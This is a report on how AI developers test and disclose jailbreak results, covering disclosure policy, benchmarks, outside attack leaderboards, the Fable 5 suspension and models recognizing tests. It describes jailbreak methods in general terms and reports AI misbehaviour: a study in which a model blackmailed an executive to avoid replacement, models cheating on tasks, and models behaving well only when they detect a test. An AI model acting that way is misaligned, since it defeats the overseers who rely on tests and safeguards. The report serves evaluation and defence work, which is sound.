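Developers still test versions that differ from the public product, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while only approved users get direct access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos. The results for harmful requests are a cautious estimate for Fable, which has additional protections.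 But the over-refusal results understate how often Fable refuses, because its filters block some harmless work that Mythos would do. The company kept the same arrangement for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Outside testers may have an even earlier version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. METR's result therefore probably overstates what the released model can do, which is the safer error for a capability test. A jailbreak test of an earlier version would be harder to interpret, because that version might not be easier to attack than the released one.

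OpenAI has become more open about changes to its models. It published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to two smaller models, with sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. It had added those models to Astra's card only two weeks earlier. Google, by contrast, relied on results from Gemini 3.7 Flash for the most severe risks of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cards change after release as well. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's health scores because the test setup was faulty, revised some of its alignment tests, and added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. A reader comparing two cards should therefore use the scores shown side by side in one of them, and note the date of the copy.

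### What developers must publish

European and American rules require developers to publish something about their tests, but none requires the counts in Kaur's template.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice send a detailed report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the test results and safeguards at a high level, and developers may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

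California's law, SB 53, requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

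New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the California law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and similar reports with each release, and can redact them on similar grounds.

All these duties concern severe risks, so the assistant's 20% failure rate on fraud would probably fall outside them, however many people it affected. Even for a catastrophic risk, a developer can summarize its results without giving the number of attacks, the attempt budget or the judge's error rate. Voluntary policies can go further, but companies can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

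### Questions to ask about a published score

A reader who sees only that 98% of attacks failed can put these questions to the developer:

- How many attacks worked, out of how many? The developer should also say whether it counted requests, responses or whole conversations.
- How many tries did the attacker get, and could the attacker change approach after a refusal?
- What was the worst category, and how many requests did it contain?
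- Who judged the responses, and how often does that judge miss harmful ones or flag safe ones?
- Which safeguards were on, and what was the result without them?
- Did the model train on these attacks, or on others from the same source?
- How often did the same version refuse harmless requests?
- What has changed between the version tested and the one people can use today?
- What result would have stopped the release, and did the developer choose it before seeing the scores?

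## Why successful attacks are withheld, and what could be published instead

The hypothetical assistant's developer could answer almost all of those questions without publishing any attacks. Its records contain the exact text of the ten successful attacks, the general method behind each, the category of each, and the totals. Some of this would help an attacker far more than the rest, so a good reason for withholding the text may not justify withholding the totals.

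### Reasons for withholding

Readers could misuse a published attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans. Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, both want much more disclosure, but they agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has blocked it. Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attacks in 2022, when a successful attack unlocked far less dangerous knowledge than it could today.

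Describing a successful attack is less risky when the description is less specific. Researchers already publish lists of the main kinds of attack, such as role-play, encoded text and translation into less common languages, so attackers would learn almost nothing if the developer revealed that six of its ten successful attacks used role-play. A newly discovered method is more sensitive, because a skilled reader might rebuild it from one sentence. Scores for each category of harm reveal less than descriptions of methods. Criminals could learn from a 20% failure rate for fraud that the model is vulnerable there, but they would find that out anyway after about five tries. For a catastrophic harm, news of even one success could encourage people to search for the attack, which may justify a short delay in reporting the count.

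An attack may also work on other developers' models, so a developer that has protected its own product can still endanger others by publishing the attack. Even a universal jailbreak may not transfer to other models, but Anthropic explicitly lets people who send it cybersecurity jailbreaks also report them to other affected companies, which suggests that it expects some to transfer. The risk of transfer is a reason to keep an attack's text from the public and share it privately with competitors, but not a reason to hide how many attacks worked.

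A fix may take months, or there may be no complete fix. Google has argued against disclosure programs for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims can be true, because blocking known attacks is easier than removing the weakness that made them possible. A complete fix is also hard to verify, because even 300 failed attempts to repeat an attack rule out only success rates above about 1%.

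A developer could withhold an attack indefinitely because its fix is unfinished. That may be right for the text of a dangerous attack, but it is a weak reason to hide the failure rate. People deciding whether to rely on a product need that figure most while the weakness remains.

Published tests also lose their value if developers train on them, whether deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. This justifies keeping attacks secret while they are still used as tests, even if the harm they cause is mild. It doesn't justify withholding the counts, or attacks that the developer has retired from its held-out set. Naming the general methods does little damage either. If a developer learns that a test includes translated requests and trains its model to handle them, the model really does improve.

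The legal and commercial costs, by contrast, apply to everything in the records. A document showing that a developer knew about a weakness could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of such lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks at all. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later withdrew its support. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has hidden a result because of it. The commercial cost is easier to see, since a company that publishes the score for its worst category will look less safe than a rival that publishes only an average.

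| Reason | Justifies hiding the attack text? | The general method? | Counts and category scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers could misuse it | Yes, while the attack works and the harm is serious | Only if the method is new | Rarely, and then briefly |
| It may work on other models | Yes, until other developers can respond | Only if the method is new | No |
| A fix may take months or not exist | Yes, for dangerous attacks | Only if the method is new | No |
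| Published tests enter training data | Yes, while the attack is still in use as a test | No | No |
| Disclosure has legal and commercial costs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mainly to protect the developer |

If a rule required every developer to publish the same counts, no company would look bad merely for being more open. That would remove much of the commercial disadvantage, but the legal risk would remain.

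### What outsiders can't check without the attacks

Without the attacks, nobody outside the company can reproduce its score. Suppose an independent laboratory writes 500 harmful requests and the assistant fails on 6% of them, compared with the published 2%. The laboratory may have written harder requests or used a stricter judge, or the company may have made a mistake. Running the company's requests on the same version would help the laboratory find the cause. If it also got about 2%, most of the gap would come from the choice of requests.

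Outsiders can't check the judge either. Publishing the ten successful attacks would let them find its false alarms, but not the harmful answers it missed among the other 490.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a flaw has been fixed or only hidden. If the assistant's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% next month, its engineers may have strengthened a safeguard, or they may have trained the model on the ten requests, replaced the hardest questions or changed the judge. Someone with the old attacks could check which explanation fits by trying them, along with fresh variations, on the new version.

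These are strong arguments for letting someone outside the company see the attacks, but not for showing them to everyone. Full publication would let anyone reproduce the score for one version, but it would spoil the test for later versions and give attackers methods to use in the meantime.

### How software security handles flaws

Software companies faced a similar conflict and settled on coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the company gets a limited time, traditionally a few months, to repair it. The researcher can then publish the finding, so the company cannot keep the flaw secret forever. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has managed this process since 1988. It accepts reports, works with every company affected and publishes an advisory after the repair.

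The deadline gives a company a reason to act, and that part of the arrangement would work well for AI. Developers of hosted models can protect every user at once by changing a filter on their own servers, whereas many software users take months to install an update.

The comparison with software bugs fails because a jailbreak may not be fully fixable. A programmer can often find the faulty code, correct it and confirm that the original attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits patterns the model learned across its training, so there may be no faulty line to correct. Engineers can lower the attack's success rate, but a reworded version may still work. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forthcoming update to an international AI standard, according to which developers can reduce jailbreaks but cannot prevent them entirely.

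It is harder to decide when to end an embargo if the attack works on many models. Companies affected by a flaw in shared software can usually install the same corrected code. AI developers would each have to adjust their own model and filters, and the slowest might need far longer than the rest. If the attack also works on a model that anyone can download, an embargo that lasts until every affected model is safe would never end, because nobody can update all the copies.

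A fixed disclosure date is more practical than waiting for a complete repair, but it shouldn't require the researcher to publish the full attack. After that date, the researcher could describe the type of weakness, name the affected products and report how often new attacks of the same type still work. The attack's exact text could stay private for longer if it would help someone cause mass harm.

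### The August 2026 proposal

Reporting a jailbreak is currently much harder than reporting an ordinary software flaw. In an August 3 article in AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. Both run programs that pay researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and let the company grade the attack by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

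Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programs they have. Google refers people to buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe an attack method and no promise of a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

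Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without an NDA and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. The channel shows that a frontier developer can accept jailbreak reports without requiring permanent silence.

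The two authors ask developers to make four changes now:

- An NDA should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It should also let them inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. An independent expert should hear appeals, and the company's leaders should have to approve any decision to overrule that expert.
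- Reporting programs should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, rather than run for a month or two on one product.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreaks and defenses with one another, using an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would vet the people submitting jailbreaks, grade each report by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how often each model was broken, how severe the attacks were, and how long the fixes took.

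Longpre, Klyman and colleagues had proposed much of this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a shared center to pass reports to every company affected. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers still decide whether to respond.

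The case for common grading is convincing, because a company that advertises its resistance to attack has an interest in rating successful attacks as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely heavily on their own experience, and researchers like them would benefit from the changes, but anyone can check the terms of the NDAs they quote. They also argue that secrecy can backfire, since researchers who dislike an agreement may refuse to take part, publish the attack anyway or sell it.

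The clearinghouse would also create risks. Its collection of working attacks would be a valuable target for thieves, and any company or agency that received an attack could leak it. Its statistics could mislead readers. If 30 people reported jailbreaks in one model and three people reported them in another, the first model might be weaker or might have attracted more testers. And since the proposed NDAs would still cover full prompts, the public could learn how quickly a developer responded but couldn't rerun the attack to check the fix.

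### What partial publication lets an outsider verify

A developer doesn't have to choose between one percentage and the full attack text.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full counts, with the attacks removed | The arithmetic, the margin of error and the worst category | The difficulty of the attacks and the judge's accuracy |
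| Redacted examples | Roughly what the developer counts as a failure | That the examples are typical and the hidden details matter |
| The attacks, after a delay | Whether the current version resists them | The original score, if the tested version is no longer available |
| Access for vetted researchers | For those researchers, the score, the judge's decisions and the effect of a fix | For everyone else, the researchers' competence and independence |
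| Results from a secret test held by an independent body | How products compare on a test that no single developer controls | The quality of the test and the body's ability to keep it secret |

Developers should at least publish full counts, which carry the least risk. Readers would learn that all ten of the assistant's failures concerned fraud, but not how to repeat them. Redacted examples add less than they seem to, because the developer has to remove the details that make an answer dangerous. A reader may see that the assistant began to explain a scam but not whether the explanation would have worked. The developer could also pick the least embarrassing examples, unless they are drawn at random.

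Publishing successful attacks after a delay is a good way to test a fix. Anyone could try last year's attacks on the current model, and if one worked, that would prove the weakness remained. A failed attack would be weaker evidence of a fix, because the company may have trained the model on those attacks. To check last year's score, outsiders would also need last year's model, which the company may have withdrawn.

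Vetted researchers can check the most, even in a short visit. Suppose the assistant's judge missed 15 harmful answers, so that the true failure count was 25 out of 500 instead of 10. A researcher who read a random 100 of the 490 answers marked as safe would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If the judge had missed only one, the chance would be about 20%. A day of reading could expose a seriously faulty judge but would probably miss a small error. The public would benefit only if the researcher were free to publish the result.

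Developers can make several of these arrangements more trustworthy by publishing a hash of each test prompt before they run the test. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. If the developer adds random characters to each prompt before hashing it, readers can't work out the prompt by guessing and checking. Anyone who later sees an attack can confirm that the developer hasn't altered it since the test. Hashes can't show whether the developer left an embarrassing test off the list.

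### MLCommons' AILuminate benchmarks

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops shared tests for the AI industry, has tried both secret and public prompts. Its AILuminate safety benchmark, version 1.0, has two parallel sets of prompts. Developers can use the practice set while working on a model, but the official set stays hidden so that they can't train on it. MLCommons gives each model one of five grades, from poor to excellent, by comparing its share of acceptable answers with those of reference models.

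If a model gave acceptable answers to 98% of the practice prompts but only 90% of the official ones, its developer had probably prepared for the practice set. A single secret test couldn't show this. However, two models with the same published grade may have different failure rates, and readers can't inspect the hidden prompts to see which harms they cover well.

The jailbreak benchmark that Goel and colleagues introduced in October 2025 is more open about its prompts and less open about its results. This draft, version 0.5, starts with 1,200 prompts from a public demonstration set, which cover 12 categories of harm. MLCommons first sends them to a model unchanged. Software then disguises each prompt with several widely known jailbreak techniques, and the same automated judge marks both sets of answers. The main result is the resilience gap:

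resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack

The safe rate is the share of answers that the judge finds acceptable. If a model's safe rate falls from 95% to 80% under attack, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap alone can mislead, because a second model that falls from 70% to 60% has a smaller gap but gives twice as many harmful answers under attack as the first. MLCommons therefore reports both rates along with the difference.

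Under its policy for unfinished benchmarks, MLCommons tested only models that anyone can download and left their names out of the results, so a company can't use the results to choose a safer model. Withholding names can therefore make a score as hard to use as withholding prompts. Anonymity is reasonable at this stage, though, because Goel and colleagues present the draft benchmark as a trial of the method. They planned a full version for early 2026.

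The draft also covers a limited range of attacks. Its text test uses only single messages and two broad types of technique. One wraps a request in a scenario or other text, and the other encodes it in another form. The test omits attacks that a program refines through repeated attempts. A smaller image test has 400 prompts built from 200 pictures and covers five categories of harm. The starting prompts and techniques are public, so a developer can prepare for them, and a small gap is therefore weak evidence about how a system would handle new attacks.

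MLCommons suggests that developers set the largest acceptable resilience gap for each category of harm before testing, and that they keep records for auditors, including the judge's version, each attack's settings, and a log with hashes of the prompts and responses. Both practices would be useful in a release gate. For the public, MLCommons is preparing to report results by attack family rather than individual prompt, and it is considering controlled access for researchers.

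Keeping an official test secret is harder when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the prompts there and the developer could store them unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it. This problem doesn't arise if the tester can download the model. MLCommons is independent of any one developer but not of the industry, since employees of Google and Amazon helped write the jailbreak benchmark.

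### The White House's unpublished framework

The US government has withheld its AI review framework as well as its test questions. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to this voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of these models. The tests and thresholds were classified, and the White House declined to disclose the framework even though it was unclassified. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

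In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government unit that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. Its earlier reports had given the public some information from outside the companies about models' capabilities and how they compared.

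Some of the criticism came from the industry. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that hadn't been briefed might stay out of a voluntary review because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, and noted that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview.

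More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, Semafor reported in September. They accepted in their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued four federal agencies on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) describes the group's concern that officials could use the process to favor some companies or punish others, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

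A White House spokesperson defended the decision by saying that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A Semafor column made a fuller case, acknowledging the critics' point that governments don't use secret tests to approve drugs or cars, but arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The column said the reviews mainly give the government early notice of new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private for both attack and defense.

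That argument supports secrecy for the test questions and perhaps for the thresholds, since a foreign government could learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials consider most important. It is much weaker for the review procedure and its legal basis, because publishing them wouldn't help anyone attack a model. China's standard shows that a government can publish pass marks and the minimum number of questions without publishing the questions, although the standard deals mostly with content rather than cyberattacks.

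On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter to Protect Democracy. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Most of the other records are emails telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may use a model before release, and the government argues that these names come from confidential customer lists. It withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption for classified information, although the White House had called the document unclassified in August. The government may have classified it later, or the seven pages may include thresholds that were already secret. A redacted copy could protect such thresholds and still show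 how the reviews work, but the government says it can't release any part separately. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

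## Whether models that pass withstand outside attack

Outsiders can't rerun a developer's secret tests, but they can attack the product once it is public. Every released model has passed whatever gate its developer uses, so the gate must have missed or allowed any attack that works on the released version. Some independent testers also run the same attacks on several companies' models, which allows fairer comparisons between companies than their separate system cards do.

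### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI published its first ranking of safeguards on July 29. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers built software that combines well-known jailbreak techniques and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber and similar threats. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

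The researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They also estimated what an attacker using their software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 for each of the first two models and more than $14,000 for the other two. On Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one that worked only in the cyber domain cost $24.

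That last figure is a lower bound, and it applies only to the kinds of attacks FAR.AI ran. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the leaderboard, because FAR.AI had deliberately left some attacks out and its prices assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, a skilled attacker who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

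The three-quarters cutoff also excludes attacks that work on 70% of requests and attacks that reliably unlock a single dangerous answer. A model with no universal jailbreak can therefore still have many narrower ones.

FAR.AI has an interest in the market it ranks, because it tests models for many developers before release. But the gap is too large to attribute easily to bias or the choice of cutoff. Two of the four companies had released models that an outsider could break for less than the price of a hotel room, using techniques available on public forums.

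### Expert hours and public contests

The UK's AISI, whose exercises with GPT-6 Astra concerned the model's own conduct, also has experts attack safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They had still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

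The time experts need to break a safeguard is a better measure of whether it is improving than a success rate, because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of prompts. But it varies with the experts' experience. A team that has already broken the previous version knows where to start, so the same safeguard may take a newcomer weeks. Seven hours is also only one working day for someone with the right skills.

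Gray Swan, whose prompt-injection tests appear in developers' system cards, launched a public record of its own results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, and the company keeps the test items private. The table shows its results for three models released in mid-November. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards, and the last gives the share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated.

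| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure will be lower if the successes come from a few requests that the model handles poorly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

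The differences between companies were much wider on other benchmarks. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download, 94.3% of the time. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September after its specialists found no egregious problems and the model met the company's child safety thresholds. It cheated on 62.8% of Gray Swan's ordinary tasks. Both results can be right, because passing content safety tests doesn't show whether a model will cheat.

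Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public attack models without knowing which models they are. In the contest held from November 16 to 27, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron was again the easiest, with 11.4%. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of about 133 each. A developer who hires ten testers at random could easily get a very different result from one who hires ten of the best.

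Gray Swan both sells tests to developers and ranks their models. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, and Nvidia's model came last in both the prompt-injection test and the November contest. That is some evidence that working with Gray Swan doesn't get a company a good score, although a company could still influence which benchmarks exist.

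### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around June 10, 2026, and had to withdraw it within days over one reported attack, even though the model had passed extensive tests.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch without finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. At launch, it also said that it expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower ones. It aimed to keep successful attacks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch them by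 monitoring, for which it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no other way to comply immediately.

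The directive did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking for what looked like routine software repairs. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already publicly known flaws. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

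The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, made the discovery. The finding was somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first statement suggested, because in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic and the government found that weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 spotted the same flaws, and every model they tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit.

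Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the government's testing unit, evaluated both the old and new safeguards, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Some organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

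The 99% figure comes from a known attack, so it doesn't show how the filter handles new ones. An attacker who kept repeating the old technique might also get through eventually, but Jacobs reports that, according to Anthropic, the responses that slip past the filter either contain public information or give no meaningful help. The filter also blocks more harmless programming work, and users had already complained that the first version was too strict.

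Testers had looked for a universal jailbreak before launch and found none. Amazon's researchers found a narrow one, which Anthropic had said was possible, so their finding doesn't show that the tests were wrong. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the threshold, since Anthropic tolerated narrow jailbreaks under its rule and the government acted on one. The government has not published a threshold or explained why this case crossed it, so outsiders can't say whether its rule was reasonable.

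The two sides may not have agreed on what counts as a jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a separate jailbreak claim that a security researcher made within days of the launch. Anthropic replied that the demonstration hadn't bypassed its classifiers. Outsiders can judge such a dispute only if they know what the safeguards are meant to stop. After it restored access, Anthropic published two documents that would have been more useful before June 12: a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, and a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

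### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures resistance to attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defense. An adaptive attacker studies the defense first and changes approach after every failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attackers adapted to each defense, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. Human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants defeated every defense they faced.

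That was strong evidence against trusting low scores from fixed tests, and the FAR.AI result about skilled attackers suggests that the gap remains. The work by Nasr and colleagues was weaker evidence about complete products, because the 12 defenses were research proposals, mostly attacked one at a time and without the account checks and monitoring that surround a commercial model. A method that beats one filter may take thousands of attempts, and a developer that monitors its users might stop the attacker long before the method succeeds.

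The tests of Fable 5 show that layered safeguards can help. Human red teamers, who adapt their attacks as they go, worked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that result about its own product, but FAR.AI's separate tests also found none. Neither result makes the 2025 finding obsolete, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's software and somebody still found a universal jailbreak for it. Together, these results suggest that good safeguards now slow adaptive attacks, while poor ones still fail against simple combinations of old attacks.

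A high success rate for known attacks on a fixed test is a good reason to block a release, but a low rate isn't enough to approve one, because it doesn't show how the model would do against attackers who adapt their methods. The developer has to hire such people to find out.

### Attacks that don't look like test prompts

A typical test set contains obviously harmful requests, partly because a judge can grade the answers consistently. The Amazon finding involved a request most programmers would consider normal, so a developer could run thousands of plainly malicious requests without finding it. If the developer added similar requests and counted every useful answer as a failure, the model would have to refuse much legitimate work, which is roughly what happened to Fable 5's users after the fix.

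Kaur compared public test prompts with ordinary users' questions and found little similarity in wording, but the comparison did not show what real attackers ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. Such cases show that the threat is real, but investigators learn only about attackers who are caught or noticed, so the known cases are a poor sample for building a test.

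A developer's test ends when its own model refuses, but a real attacker can also switch products, for example by trying Grok 4.5 after failing with Claude Fable 5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the industry therefore depends on the weakest models that attackers can reach. A company's strict gate does the most good when its model can do something that rivals' models can't. If a weaker and less protected model would give attackers the same help, the gate does more for the company's reputation than for public safety.

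### Models that recognize a test

A model can pass a test because it has detected that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes the general problem. If the conversation contains any clue that it is an evaluation, a model that follows its rules only when it detects the clue can behave identically under test to one that always follows them. Test results alone can't distinguish the two models, even though they can behave differently in use.

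Researchers have measured such differences in models' behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in a fictional company where they could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was probably a test. The comparison is only suggestive because the model sorted the runs itself, and it may have been more likely to call a scenario a test when it had already decided against blackmail. OpenAI's later study of warnings found the opposite, with better conduct in real use than in tests.

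How much a clean result is worth depends on how reliably the model recognizes tests. Suppose a flawed model detects a share r of all tests and behaves well in those. In the rest, it misbehaves with probability q. Its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is

[1 − (1 − r) × q]^n

A sound model always passes, so the probability that a flawed model passes is also the likelihood ratio Λ of a flawed model to a sound one. The table gives the results for 500 tests when q is 10%.

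| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance that the flawed model passes all 500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

A large test therefore loses little if the model occasionally recognizes that it is being tested, but becomes worthless if the model almost always does. Anthropic found strong signs of recognition in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is far below the dangerous range in the table. But if a flawed model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching, r can be close to 100% even though the model often mistakes real use for a test. All 500 tests may also share one artificial feature, such as an email address that couldn't exist, and a model that notices it would recognize all of them.

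A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters more for tests of conduct than for attack success rates. A jailbreak request is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so recognizing the tester is less likely to change the model's response. Recognition could still lower the measured attack success rate if the model has learned to refuse requests that resemble well-known test sets.

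### Safety claims that behavior can't settle

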